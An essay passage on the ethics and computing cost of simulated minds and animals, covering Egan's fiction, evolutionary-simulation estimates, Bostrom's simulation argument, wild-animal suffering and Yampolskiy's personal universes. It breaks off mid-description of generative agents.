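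He therefore suggests letting other people sue on the mouse's behalf and keep part of any damages. This would give researchers a reason to avoid abuse and outsiders a reason to look for it. He admits that these outsiders would also profit if more mice were abused, but suggests that companies selling liability insurance to researchers might help limit this.

A lawsuit would still need evidence. Outsiders can't easily see what happens inside a private computer, and no court could settle whether the mouse had felt anything. The law could avoid the second problem by prohibiting certain actions, such as running an emulation's pain circuits without a licence, so that nobody would have to prove suffering. Laboratories could automatically log every run, and inspectors could check those logs much more easily than they can check how someone handled a living mouse.

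## The Autoverse: evolving intelligent life inside a computer

An emulated mouse copies a living one, so we can at least start from what we know about mice. Animals that evolved inside a simulated world would have no living originals, and nobody would have chosen what they could feel. The Australian writer Greg Egan imagined such a world in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). Nobody has built anything like it, and Egan later decided that doing so would be a moral disaster.

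### A world of shortcuts and a world with its own chemistry

Egan calls the novel's uploads Copies. Paul Durham's Copy wakes in a bedroom where the program computes only what he might notice. It traces light rays backwards from the cells of his simulated retinas to determine what he is looking at, so a painting behind him becomes a single grey rectangle of average brightness. When he eats toast, "a patchwork of empirical rules" produces the taste and adjusts the nutrient levels in his saliva without simulating any molecules. The people in the street are a recording, and they feel as hard as steel. He kicks a neighbour's door with all his strength and doesn't scratch the paint.

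The program models Durham's body in much finer detail, down to the parts of cells, and his neurons in the most detail. Even with the shortcuts elsewhere, he runs seventeen times slower than a living person.

The Autoverse, the novel's other kind of world, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The best-known real example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell fills if exactly three of its eight neighbours are full, and a full cell stays full only if two or three are. The Autoverse's rules are more elaborate and produce a chemistry simpler than ours. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, contrasts this world, where everything follows from the bottom up, with the Copies, whom the novel describes as "cheats" with no underlying logic.

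The patchwork needs little computing power, and its owner decides what goes into it. No animal there can feel anything unless somebody deliberately simulates its brain. But mould could never evolve on Durham's toast, because the toast has no chemistry for a mutation to exploit. A bacterium in the Autoverse could in principle give rise to anything its chemistry allows, but the computer has to simulate every molecule, whether or not anyone is watching, and the owner no longer decides what lives there. This takes so much computing power that the Autoverse's hobbyists have only simple micro-organisms, which don't seem to evolve, according to Danny Reviews' *Permutation City*.

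One hobbyist, Maria Deluca, gets a bacterium to adapt. Durham then hires her to design the seed of a whole living planet, although Egan's 2007 synopsis of *Permutation City* says that growing it would take far more than all the world's computers. Egan solves this problem with the "dust theory", which holds that a simulated world can carry on after its computer is switched off. He doesn't take the theory very seriously, because it predicts far more chaos around us than we see, but it works in the novel. The bacterium's descendants eventually include the Lambertians, insect-like creatures that think in swarms and reject the idea that anyone created them.

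### Egan's retraction

Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a page of questions and answers that he put online in 2007, names what he regrets most about the novel. It is his uncritical treatment of letting intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse. Some years after publication, he realised that anyone who actually did this "would have to be utterly morally bankrupt". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolving intelligent life from micro-organisms would cause immense suffering, with billions of sentient creatures living, struggling and dying along the way.
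2. It is wrong to inflict immense suffering on others without a good enough justification.
3. The fact that our own ancestors suffered in the same way doesn't justify inflicting it on anyone else.
4. There is no other good enough justification.
5. So it would be wrong to evolve intelligent life in this way.

Egan states the claims about suffering and our ancestors but leaves the other two premises implicit. He doesn't object to evolving programs for simple tasks, but he calls it an abomination to breed, assess and kill millions of sentient ones.

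"Morally bankrupt" is a judgement on the person as well as the act. It seems too harsh for someone who hasn't noticed the problem, and Egan himself didn't notice it for years. It better fits someone who has heard the argument and goes ahead anyway, like Daniel Cliff, the main character of Egan's story *Crystal Nights* (2008). Cliff, a billionaire, uses an extremely fast processor to evolve crab-like creatures called Phites. He tries to hire an AI researcher, Julie Dehghani, who turns him down for Egan's reasons.

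### When would the suffering start?

Life existed on Earth for about three billion years before nervous systems evolved. If microbes feel nothing, a designer could simulate that whole period without hurting anyone, or leave it out. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that computers run on electricity, so an engineer who wants intelligence doesn't have to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy.

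This shortens the dangerous part of the experiment but doesn't remove it, because microbes would still have to evolve into animals before intelligent life appeared. A careful designer would have to stop before any of the animals could suffer, and might not know when that was. In *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, Basl imagines programs that mutate and reproduce according to how well they solve problems chosen to encourage consciousness. Even if conscious programs evolved, the researchers might not notice, or know what was good or bad for the programs. Life in the Autoverse might not even have neurons to look for, since something else could serve the same function.

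In *Crystal Nights*, Daniel stops the killing only when he finds that the Phites talk about grief. This is very late, because a creature can suffer from hunger without being able to talk about it, and hundreds of millions of Phite tribes have already starved.

### Could evolution work without pain?

Natural selection requires only that creatures vary, pass on their differences, and leave different numbers of offspring. None of this requires pain, and Tierra's programs evolved parasites without anything like it. A designer could also delete the less successful creatures instantly. Daniel erases ten million Phites this way and feels no guilt, because he thinks no extinction has ever been more painless.

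But pain might evolve anyway because it is useful. People born without the ability to feel it often injure themselves badly, even though they know injuries are dangerous. An animal that can't reason about danger would presumably do worse.

Readers of the story argued about this in the comments on Vector's *BSFA nominee*, a 2009 discussion on a science fiction magazine's website. One reader thought software wouldn't need pain, because a program can be given ten points for finding food and lose ten for lacking shelter. A slug needs pain, the reader argued, because it can't look up its score. Others replied that the Phites have simulated bodies and brains, and that their survival depends on the physics of their world. One added that a line of code comparing two numbers might do no more for a Phite than a single neuron does for us, and that hunger would arise from millions of such lines.

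The replies are more convincing for a world like the Autoverse. A designer could keep a score, but the animals would have no access to it unless they evolved a way to sense how they were doing. It is less clear whether that sense would have to feel bad. David Pearce has argued that differences in pleasure could guide behaviour as well as pain does, so that an injured animal would feel less good without feeling bad. A designer could try to start with such animals, but would have to watch for mutations that introduced pain.

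Mercy could also interfere with the goal. Daniel considers making starvation quicker for the Phites, but a colleague warns that a long period of hunger drives them to improve. There is probably no way to skip the intermediate stages, either. Egan thinks it would almost certainly be impossible to work out a Copy's state ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. The same presumably applies to evolution, where computing the states in between means running the animals' lives.

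### Do good lives make up for bad ones?

Egan's argument is only about the suffering, but animals in an evolving world might also enjoy food, warmth and company, and their intelligent descendants might flourish for millions of years. Daniel asks Julie whether she isn't grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors went through. She is, but says that nobody inflicted their suffering deliberately and that humans could not have come to exist any other way.

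Enough happiness could outweigh the suffering and justify the experiment if we simply add up welfare. The experiment is much harder to defend if we think individuals have rights, because an animal that starves soon after birth doesn't benefit from the happiness of an intelligent being born a hundred million years later.

Intelligent life isn't guaranteed to evolve in the simulation either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, even if this happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence would evolve again. Simulated animals could go hungry for a billion years without producing any intelligent beings who would be grateful for that history.

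A designer might also have better options. A Phite named Primo tells Daniel that the Phites' lives would have been easier if Daniel had waited for a more powerful machine. Daniel says he had no choice because he was in a race, and he tells Julie that evolution is the only way she will see AI in her lifetime. His claim about evolution was easier to believe in 2008, before companies produced very capable AI by training networks on data. Those systems raise their own questions about sentience, but they make it hard to argue that creating artificial intelligence requires starving generations of simulated crabs. Durham instead wants to give his Copies real aliens to meet. That might require evolution, but it is a much weaker reason for causing so much pain.

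### Does it matter that nature did the same?

The fact that living things starve under natural selection doesn't show that a designer may starve them too. Natural selection has no intentions, so it can't be blamed, just as a volcano can't be blamed for burying a town, though a person who deliberately set it off would be a murderer.

A designer who only writes the laws of a world and plants a seed is still responsible if its inhabitants starve, because the designer would know that famines were likely, could have written different laws, and could step in at any time. Gualeni (2020), in *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, makes this point using the traditional distinction between moral evils, which people commit, and natural evils, such as earthquakes. In a virtual world, the developers are responsible for the natural evils too.

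Egan's premise about our ancestors is therefore his strongest. His weakest is the assumption that nothing else could justify the experiment, which someone who judges actions by total welfare could reject. Even that person would need good evidence that the lives would be worth living on balance and that no kinder method would work.

### How much computing would it take?

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They started with the roughly 10^19 insects alive today and gave each one 10^5 neurons, about as many as a fruit fly has, which makes 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to simulate these 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time. The speed it needs is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the number of operations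 a second for each neuron, which depends on the level of detail:

| Model | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, at the coarsest | 1 | 10^34 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10^10 | about 10^44 |

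The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but its figures multiply to 10^34 at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. If computers kept improving at the rate they were then, tenfold every 6.7 years, another century would bring that to about 10^31, still a thousand times too slow for the least demanding option. The fastest supercomputers now reach around 10^18.

Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiency, though. Much of natural selection acts on traits like resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. For very simple neurons, a reduction of 5 would leave a hopeless 10^32 operations a second, while a reduction of 25 would leave 10^12,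 which an ordinary laptop can do.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that nervous systems performed about 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom's figure for very simple neurons, 10^37 operations a second for a year, comes to about 3 × 10^44, some 3,000 times more. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that Cotra had left out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Shulman and Bostrom left it out too, but they doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An abstract world of puzzles might work better and need far less computation. The Autoverse is near the opposite extreme because it computes the chemistry of an entire planet.

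The same figures can be used to estimate how much suffering might be involved. If each of the 10^19 insects lived for a year, a billion years would contain 10^28 insect lives. If insects can suffer, Egan's "billions" would be a huge understatement. But many of the ways to reduce the computing power needed would also make the experiment less cruel. For example, testing each creature on a short puzzle instead of simulating its whole life would take less computing power and give the creature less time to suffer.

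### What would the makers owe their creatures?

A designer might claim that the creatures have no right to complain, because they wouldn't exist otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reply with the example of a robot that has a mind like ours and costs $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their happy child on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. The parents wouldn't have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him.

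Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers owe such beings more than they owe human strangers, because the maker of an artificial mind causes it to exist and may choose much of what it is like, perhaps even its usual level of happiness. Someone running a world of conscious characters would have even more power. That person could send disasters, raise the dead and go back to a saved point, and would therefore have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering.

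Their argument applies most clearly to creatures like the Lambertians. They are less sure about a steer that has a happy life on a ranch and is then killed for meat. Nearly all the animals in an evolving world would be more like the steer than the child. But even if a designer owed these animals much less than a parent owes a child, it could be wrong to let them starve.

They also propose two principles for designing AI, both of which would be hard to follow in an evolving world. The Emotional Alignment Design Policy says that an artificial being should provoke reactions that match its real moral status. Nothing in evolution ensures that creatures look as sentient as they are, and people might feel little for a swarm of insect-like aliens, however intelligent. Designers could partly correct this by changing how the creatures appear on screen.

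The Excluded Middle Policy is harder to satisfy. Under it, we should create only AIs whose moral status is clear, either because they obviously feel nothing or because they obviously deserve rights, which we must then respect. On the way from microbes to intelligent life, evolution would almost certainly produce something like worms and insects, and people disagree about whether those are sentient. Anyone who accepts the policy should therefore reject the Autoverse, even if they aren't convinced that its animals would suffer.

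Gualeni discusses games and training simulations whose inhabitants deserve moral consideration, and compares their developers to people who use animals, to parents, and to the creator in the problem of evil. If it is wrong to keep animals in a circus, it is wrong to keep such beings in a game for our amusement, although a utilitarian might allow it if it brought a greater benefit. Parents shouldn't knowingly have a child who will live in captivity, and developers have less excuse than parents because they make the world as well as the beings in it. The problem of evil is how a good and all-powerful God could allow suffering. Developers aren't all-powerful, but they can prevent the harm by leaving these beings out.

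That last argument may rule out too much, since parents could also prevent all harm to their children by not having any. Gualeni proposes that developers could get artificial beings' consent by telling them what a world is like and letting them decide whether to enter it and when to leave. This might work for beings that already exist and can understand the offer, but creatures that evolve in a simulated world are born into it, and simple ones such as worms couldn't understand the offer anyway. The most a designer could do is give the intelligent ones a way to leave. At the start of *Permutation City*, Durham secretly disables this exit before he wakes his fifth Copy, because the first four all shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking.

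Basl would treat artificial minds as research subjects, with a presumption against creating any that have the capacities of birds, mammals or humans. Researchers could overcome the presumption by showing that they are very unlikely to create a moral patient, which they could probably do for simulated microbes. They could also find out what is good for their creatures and treat them accordingly, which is reasonable for a few programs in a laboratory but hardly possible for a planet full of new species. Or they could argue that the research is valuable enough to justify the harm, as some people do for experiments on animals. A Kantian would require the research to be much more valuable than a utilitarian would.

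### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 Thomas Metzinger proposed a stricter rule, a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The ban would clearly cover the Autoverse. Metzinger worries about an explosion of suffering, because people could copy a conscious program in enormous numbers before anyone understood what made it suffer. The ban would allow time to find out, and governments could revise it as knowledge improved.

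Other cases are less clear because the risk of creating consciousness depends on which theory is right. On Tomasik's view, even simple learning programs carry some risk, but on integrated information theory, no program on an ordinary computer does. The word "knowingly" also discourages companies from investigating the risk, since a company that never investigated could say it didn't know.

A ban meant to last until we understand consciousness better could delay that understanding. Basl suggests that we may not be able to settle what consciousness is until someone creates an artificial one. Metzinger could reply that we can first learn plenty from humans and animals, and that an experiment with one small artificial mind would be much easier to justify than one with a planet of them.

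People who think creating good lives is valuable might also object that a ban would prevent happy minds from existing. This is a weak objection to a temporary ban, which would only delay their creation, because minds that don't exist yet can't suffer from the delay.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Daniel tells Julie that if he doesn't evolve AI, someone with worse intentions will, and she asks how his project would stop them. It wouldn't, but his worry does apply to a ban that only careful researchers obeyed. Governments' ability to enforce a ban depends partly on how much computation could be saved, which Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate. An experiment that needed thousands of supercomputers would be hard to hide, but nobody could police one that ran on a laptop.

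## A simulated Earth: the cost of including its wildlife

Someone building a simulated world full of animals could model it on the Earth instead of evolving one from scratch. Most thinking about simulated Earths goes back to an argument about simulated people that Nick Bostrom published in 2003. His estimate of the computation needed to run them leaves out all other animals.

### Bostrom's argument and its arithmetic

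Bostrom imagined future civilisations running "ancestor-simulations", in which conscious simulated people live through a history like ours. He argued that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run them do so in significant numbers.
3. We are almost certainly living in one.

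The reasoning depends on proportions. Let p be the share of civilisations that survive long enough, q the share of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people who are simulated is

pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand survives (p), one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations (q), and each interested one runs a billion (N). Then pqN is 1,000, and 99.9% of people are simulated. Someone who can't tell whether they are simulated should bet that they are. Since N could be enormous, this conclusion fails only if p or q is very close to zero.

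The argument assumes that a program can be conscious, and it doesn't establish which of the three statements is true. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it.

To show that N could be large, Bostrom estimated the computing needed for all human thought so far:

100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for each brain

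He gave the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but the factors multiply to about 10^34 to 10^37. The error hardly matters, because he expected a computer with the mass of a planet to perform 10^42 operations a second. Even at the higher total, it could simulate all of human mental history in at most 15 millionths of a second.

This covers only the brains. Bostrom thought simulating the surroundings could take much less computing power, because they only have to be detailed enough that the simulated people don't notice anything wrong. The program could omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and generate microscopic details when someone looks through a microscope. It would have access to everyone's brain, so it might be able to predict where they were about to look. If somebody spotted a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's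 memory or go back to a saved point.

### Does the Earth need more energy than a galaxy can supply?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza worked out what it would cost to leave nothing out. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from a physical limit on how much information a region can hold:

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here R is the region's radius, E is the energy in it, including the energy equivalent of its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, I is about 10^75 bits. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Even at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, erasing all the Earth's bits once would take more energy than converting 100,000 suns entirely into energy would release. The computer would need roughly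 the same amount again for every time step.

Vazza then tried a coarser Earth. Detectors pick up high-energy neutrinos that have passed right through the planet, so he argued that the simulation must represent even the interior finely enough to carry them, down to about 10^-21 centimetres. Storing this version would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but running it would be hopeless. The time steps would have to be so short that even a black hole used as a computer would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years for each simulated second. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but its own 4.2 × 10^13 seconds come to 1.3 million.)

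Bostrom replies that this misses the point, because a neutrino detector can give a plausible reading without anyone simulating the interior of the Earth. Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza in a commentary in the same journal. Their summary, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, says that a simulation needs to reproduce people's experience, not all of physics.

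Vazza had partly anticipated this. He accepts that a simulation of one person's brain, with everything else a hallucination, would face no obvious physical limit. But he thinks a world that many people share would soon need enormous detail, because their experiments have to agree. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without showing it, and that results have to agree only where somebody checks them. They seem to be right that his figures don't apply to the kind of simulation Bostrom described. But keeping millions of faked experiments consistent would still take computing power, and neither side has estimated how much. Vazza (2026) wrote in April that he stood by his result.

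### A thousand insect neurons for every human one

Vazza's coarser Earth needs about 10^82 operations for each simulated second. At Bostrom's rates, simulating every living insect's brain neuron by neuron would take at most 10^30, so the animals would add almost nothing to the total. But in a simulation that computes only brains and appearances, the animals could easily account for the largest share of the computation.

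Shulman and Bostrom's figures of 10^19 living insects and 10^5 neurons per insect give a total of 10^24 insect neurons. Eight billion people with 86 billion neurons each have about 7 × 10^20, so insects have about 1,450 times as many neurons as people.

Both insect figures are rough. The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, but a honeybee has nearly a million and the tiniest wasps have fewer than 10,000. The number of insects is even less certain. Yuval Rosenberg and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's soils contain about 10^19 arthropods, but some 95% of these are mites and springtails, which aren't insects in the strict sense. Leaving them out gives a much lower count:

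| Living insects | Neurons in each | Insect neurons for each human neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 100,000 | about 1,450 |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | about 145 |
| 5 × 10^17 | 100,000 | about 70 |
| 5 × 10^17 | 10,000 | about 7 |

The computation required might depend on the number of synapses instead of neurons. A fly's neuron has about 400 synapses and a human's has several thousand, which would reduce the factor of 1,450 to between 100 and 200. With the same correction, insects would need no more computation than people on the lowest estimates in the table, but would still need more on the others.

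Insects' lead over humans in total neuron activity is much larger over the whole of history than it is today, because the world was full of insects when it had very few people. Bostrom's 100 billion people lived five trillion years in total, which comes to about 4 × 10^23 neuron-years. If there have been 10^24 insect neurons throughout the past 50,000 years, the insects' total is 5 × 10^28 neuron-years, more than 100,000 times as much. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would then need nearly two seconds to simulate history instead of 15 millionths of a second. Including insects therefore wouldn't make an ancestor-simulation impossible, but it would use enough computing power for 100,000 human histories with faked insects, which is a strong reason to fake them.

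The reason is much weaker for larger animals. The world has perhaps 50 billion wild birds. If each had 200 million neurons, roughly as many as a great tit, they would add about 1.5% to the computation needed to simulate the people alive today. All the world's dogs would add less than 1%. A builder who simplified the insects could therefore still give real brains to the animals people know best.

Whether a faked insect could feel anything depends on how the builder fakes it. Bostrom suggests that simulators might use stored statistical patterns to produce minor human characters who have no conscious experience, and the same method would work for beetles. Tomasik considers the extreme case of a creature that looks up every response in a giant table. He thinks it would probably not be conscious, because it retrieves each response without going through the process that would have produced it.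 Consciousness would be harder to rule out in a simplified working model of an insect's brain.

The simulation argument leaves open whether we are simulated at all, and a builder studying insects would have reason to include real ones. So even someone who believes the third of Bostrom's statements can't safely conclude that the insects around us are fakes and that crushing them is harmless. Bostrom advises being kind to people and animals whether or not we live in a simulation.

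### When a fake animal gives itself away

A historian might want to simulate the locust swarms that stripped farms on the American plains in the 1870s. To reproduce what happened, the program only needs data on which fields the locusts ate and when, which it could take from a map. If the map were wrong, the simulated harvests would not match the written records.

The historian can't use the map to find out whether an earlier harvest would have saved the farms. The locusts might have stayed longer or flown somewhere else, so the program needs a model of what makes locusts land and leave. There are no records of harvests that never happened, so a mistake in this model could easily go unnoticed. The historian would have to test the model on swarms that the modellers hadn't used to build it.

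Ecologists often have this problem, because they want to predict what animals will do in conditions nobody has seen. If a new pesticide damaged honeybees' sense of direction, simulated bees that follow recorded flight paths would still find their hives, and the simulation would wrongly show that the pesticide was safe. But ecologists don't always need to simulate individual brains. For example, a model that groups animals into cohorts may be enough to predict how much grass a herd will eat.

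Entertainment is the easiest purpose to satisfy, since most visitors to a wood would never notice if its beetles had no past, though a resident naturalist might. If she puts a ring on a robin's leg, the program has to store a record of that robin and bring it back with the ring on, a year older. If she maps the wiring of a fly's brain, the program has to generate a connectome that explains how the fly behaved that morning and also fits the next fly she examines. It could store one good fly connectome and vary it slightly each time, which would take far less computation than running every fly in the world. But each new way of checking adds to what the program must keep consistent. David Pearce suggests in HedWeb that intervening whenever people came close to discovering the truth could use up all the computation saved.

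### What a faithful copy of nature would contain

Faking animals also avoids a moral problem. A faithful copy of wild nature might contain more suffering than happiness, mainly because so many animals die young. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs a year for three years. If the frog population is stable, only about two of the 6,000 offspring live long enough to replace their parents, and the rest starve, dry out, fall ill or get eaten. Many fish and insects have even more young.

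Tomasik argues that these early deaths probably outweigh the good in wild animals' lives, since most animals die too young to enjoy much. He has warned that future civilisations might repeat this on a vast scale by simulating evolution on many kinds of planet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* also lists detailed simulations of evolution among the possible sources of s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). In these cases the suffering would be an unwanted side effect.

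The argument depends heavily on what dying is like, as the frog example shows. If all 6,000 offspring suffered for ten minutes as they died, the total would be 1,000 hours of suffering. If the two survivors lived for four years each, they would have about 70,000 hours of life between them. Even mildly pleasant lives would outweigh the deaths, unless a minute of dying was far worse than a minute of ordinary life was good. But if the young starved for a whole day, the suffering would total 144,000 hours.

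Many of the 6,000 also die as eggs, before they have a nervous system that could feel anything, and it isn't certain that tadpoles are sentient. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that evolution should produce more suffering than enjoyment in species where most offspring die, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in that argument and concluded that either could outweigh the other. Nobody knows how to compare a frog's good hours with a tadpole's bad ones, so Tomasik's conclusion is a serious possibility but isn't established.

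The possibility that simulated animals would suffer is reason enough for a builder to ask whether the simulation needs animals that can. In Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, Rick Searle applies four tests that American committees use for animal research. The work should be able to produce new information, teach something that no alternative could, yield important knowledge and treat the animals humanely. He thinks a realistic ancestor-simulation would pass only the first. Someone who wants to experience the Battle of Gettysburg, for instance, doesn't need the wounded soldiers or horses to feel pain.

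Searle also doubts that rerunning evolution would teach an advanced civilisation much, because people who fully understood evolution could work out the alternatives without rerunning it. He may be too confident, since a process can follow simple, well-understood rules and still be impossible to predict without running it, as in the Game of Life. Pearce objects regardless of what we could learn, because computing power used for a world like ours can't be used for a much happier one. He asks why anyone who could create paradises would choose to recreate nature's cruelties.

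People might also create suffering animals by accident. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, examines large social simulations, which model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. He gives about a 60% chance that simulations of this size with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress doesn't stop in the next century. If they do, he gives a 40% chance that people will run large numbers of them without realising that the minds are conscious, a 60% chance that people will do so knowingly, and a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. These figures add up to more than 100% because the first two outcomes could both happen.

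Together, these guesses imply a 24% chance of unknowingly mass-producing conscious minds. Saad is writing about simulated societies, but the danger of not realising seems greater for wildlife, because a simulated vole can't tell anyone that it is in pain. Researchers simulating ecosystems could take a precaution he discusses for animal experiments, which is to use stand-ins that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. But stand-ins that behave differently from living animals are no use for studying the behaviour that pain produces.

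### Moving wild animals into a simulation

Some people who worry about wild animals would like to upload them into a simulated environment where we could prevent harm. The program could provide food in winter and cure diseases. In one version, predators could keep hunting because any animal that died could be restored from a backup. As with the laboratory mouse, restoring the animal wouldn't undo its fear and pain, so a humane version would at least have to block these during an attack. It might be simpler to have the wolves chase puppet deer that aren't conscious.

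Including Earth's wildlife is far beyond our present means. Even at the optimistic estimate of $100 million for a mouse connectome, mapping a thousand mice from one wood would cost $100 billion. Simulating the brains of all living insects, at a modest 1,000 operations a second for each neuron, would take about a billion of today's fastest supercomputers. Any wild animals left behind would keep breeding, so the rescuers would have to copy every new generation or stop the animals from reproducing.

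Preventing early deaths would also change how the animals live. If all 6,000 of a frog's young survived and bred at the same rate, one pair would have 18 million grandchildren. The program could add more space for a while, but a population that grew 3,000-fold each generation would soon exceed any computer's capacity. The program would have to make nearly all the eggs infertile or replace most of the tadpoles with puppets. A visitor might see the same pond full of spawn, but natural selection would have almost stopped, because hardly any conscious frog would die before breeding.

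Whether this is still nature depends on what people value about nature. Someone who loves seeing frogs in a pond might lose nothing. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in 1982 that a restored landscape can lack part of the original's value even if it looks identical, because its history is different, much as a perfect forgery lacks part of a painting's value. On his view, a managed simulation would be far from wild nature, since people would decide what every animal ate and which ones bred. That may be a real loss, but mainly to people who care about wildness, and it is hard to see why animals should starve to preserve it.

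A more serious doubt is that the animals in the simulation might not be the ones we set out to help. The scanning method researchers now envisage for uploads kills the animal and slices its brain. If a person survives as long as their memories and character continue, a mouse might survive in a similar way, although it has fewer memories to carry over. But some philosophers hold that an animal is a particular living body. If they are right, uploading would kill the mouse and create a happy replica of it. The mouse also can't weigh this risk and accept it, as a human volunteer could.

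If the copies aren't the same animals, there is little reason to copy wild ones. Anyone who wanted more happy mice could create new simulated ones and leave the living mice alone, or copy one mouse many times. If the copies are the same animals, uploading could save a mouse that would otherwise have starved next week. Uploading a healthy mouse with a good year ahead of it would still be a gamble, because the copy might turn out to be a different animal. The rescuers could therefore begin with dying animals, which have the least to lose.

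## An uploaded person's private world: what should its animals be?

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes simulated worlds that would each exist for one person, whereas a reserve for rescued wildlife would exist for its animals. Nobody has built a personal universe, but programs that could supply its animals already exist and are improving quickly.

### A universe for each person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, starts from a problem in AI safety. To make a superintelligent AI do what people want, its makers must find out what each person values, combine everyone's values into one set of goals, and build a system that pursues those goals. Yampolskiy thinks combining the values is the hardest part, because people want incompatible things and any way of merging their preferences would probably sacrifice someone's interests.

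He proposes that the AI run a separate universe for each person instead of combining everyone's values. It would keep adjusting each universe to suit its owner, who could have a quiet wood and a dog, or be a king or a slave. The world could be unfair or dangerous if its owner liked it that way. The owner could be an upload or a living human with robots looking after their body. Two people who agreed on a set of values could share a world, with the option of a "divorce".

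The proposal assumes the AI already knows what everyone values. Another AI would have to run the physical world, protect the computers and share out their computing power. Yampolskiy says the arrangement would be better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to go unmet. He overlooks people who want something a private world can't supply, such as an end to hunger in the physical world or the love of a particular person.

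It also leaves open who else would live there. Yampolskiy mentions philosophical zombies, which behave like conscious beings but feel nothing, and non-player characters, the gaming term for characters that no player controls. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, ask what would follow if some of these characters could feel. An upload could leave out all such characters, but few people would stay happy for long without company. A character might suffer because the upload was cruel or didn't realise that something hurt, or for unrelated reasons, such as boredom or an attack by another character. The characters' total suffering might even outweigh the upload's own happiness.

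### Three ways to supply a dog

If the upload wants a dog, the AI could emulate a real dog's brain, script the dog's behaviour, or have a trained model generate it. The scripted and model-driven dogs would both be puppet animals.

A dog has roughly 2.2 billion neurons. At the rate Sandberg and Bostrom give for simple spiking neurons, emulating them would take about 2.6 × 10^16 operations a second, less than 3% of what the upload's own brain needs. Mapping the dog's brain would cost about $3 billion at $1.40 a neuron, the optimistic figure for a mouse, but every private world could then use copies of the same dog.

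A script takes very little computation to run. It usually consists of a list of states, such as "following" and "eating", with rules for switching between them. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes handwritten rules as still the most common way to make game characters, but nobody can write a rule for everything that might happen in an open world. If the upload builds a raft and calls the dog aboard, a dog with no rule for rafts may walk into the river.

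A trained model can make up a response to the raft. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs about 200 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the dog needed ten tokens a second, its decisions would take 2 × 10^12 operations a second, not counting the computation needed to draw the dog. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what the emulated dog needs.

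| Dog | Operations per second | Realism | Moral risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated | about 2.6 × 10^16 | As good as the copy | High if uploads can feel |
| Scripted | Negligible | Fails in situations nobody foresaw | Very low |
| Model-driven | about 2 × 10^12, plus the graphics | Convincing, with lapses of memory | Unclear |

Cost is therefore a weak reason to deny the upload a single emulated dog, but it would be a stronger reason to deny them a forest full of emulated animals.

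### How a language model plays a character

Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all played by the language model behind an early version of ChatGPT. A language model continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt, and keeps no memory of its own from one prompt to the next. The team's program therefore stores a list of sentences for each character, such as "The refrigerator is empty", with the time of each event. The list soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt, so the program gives every memory a score:

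score = recency + importance + relevance

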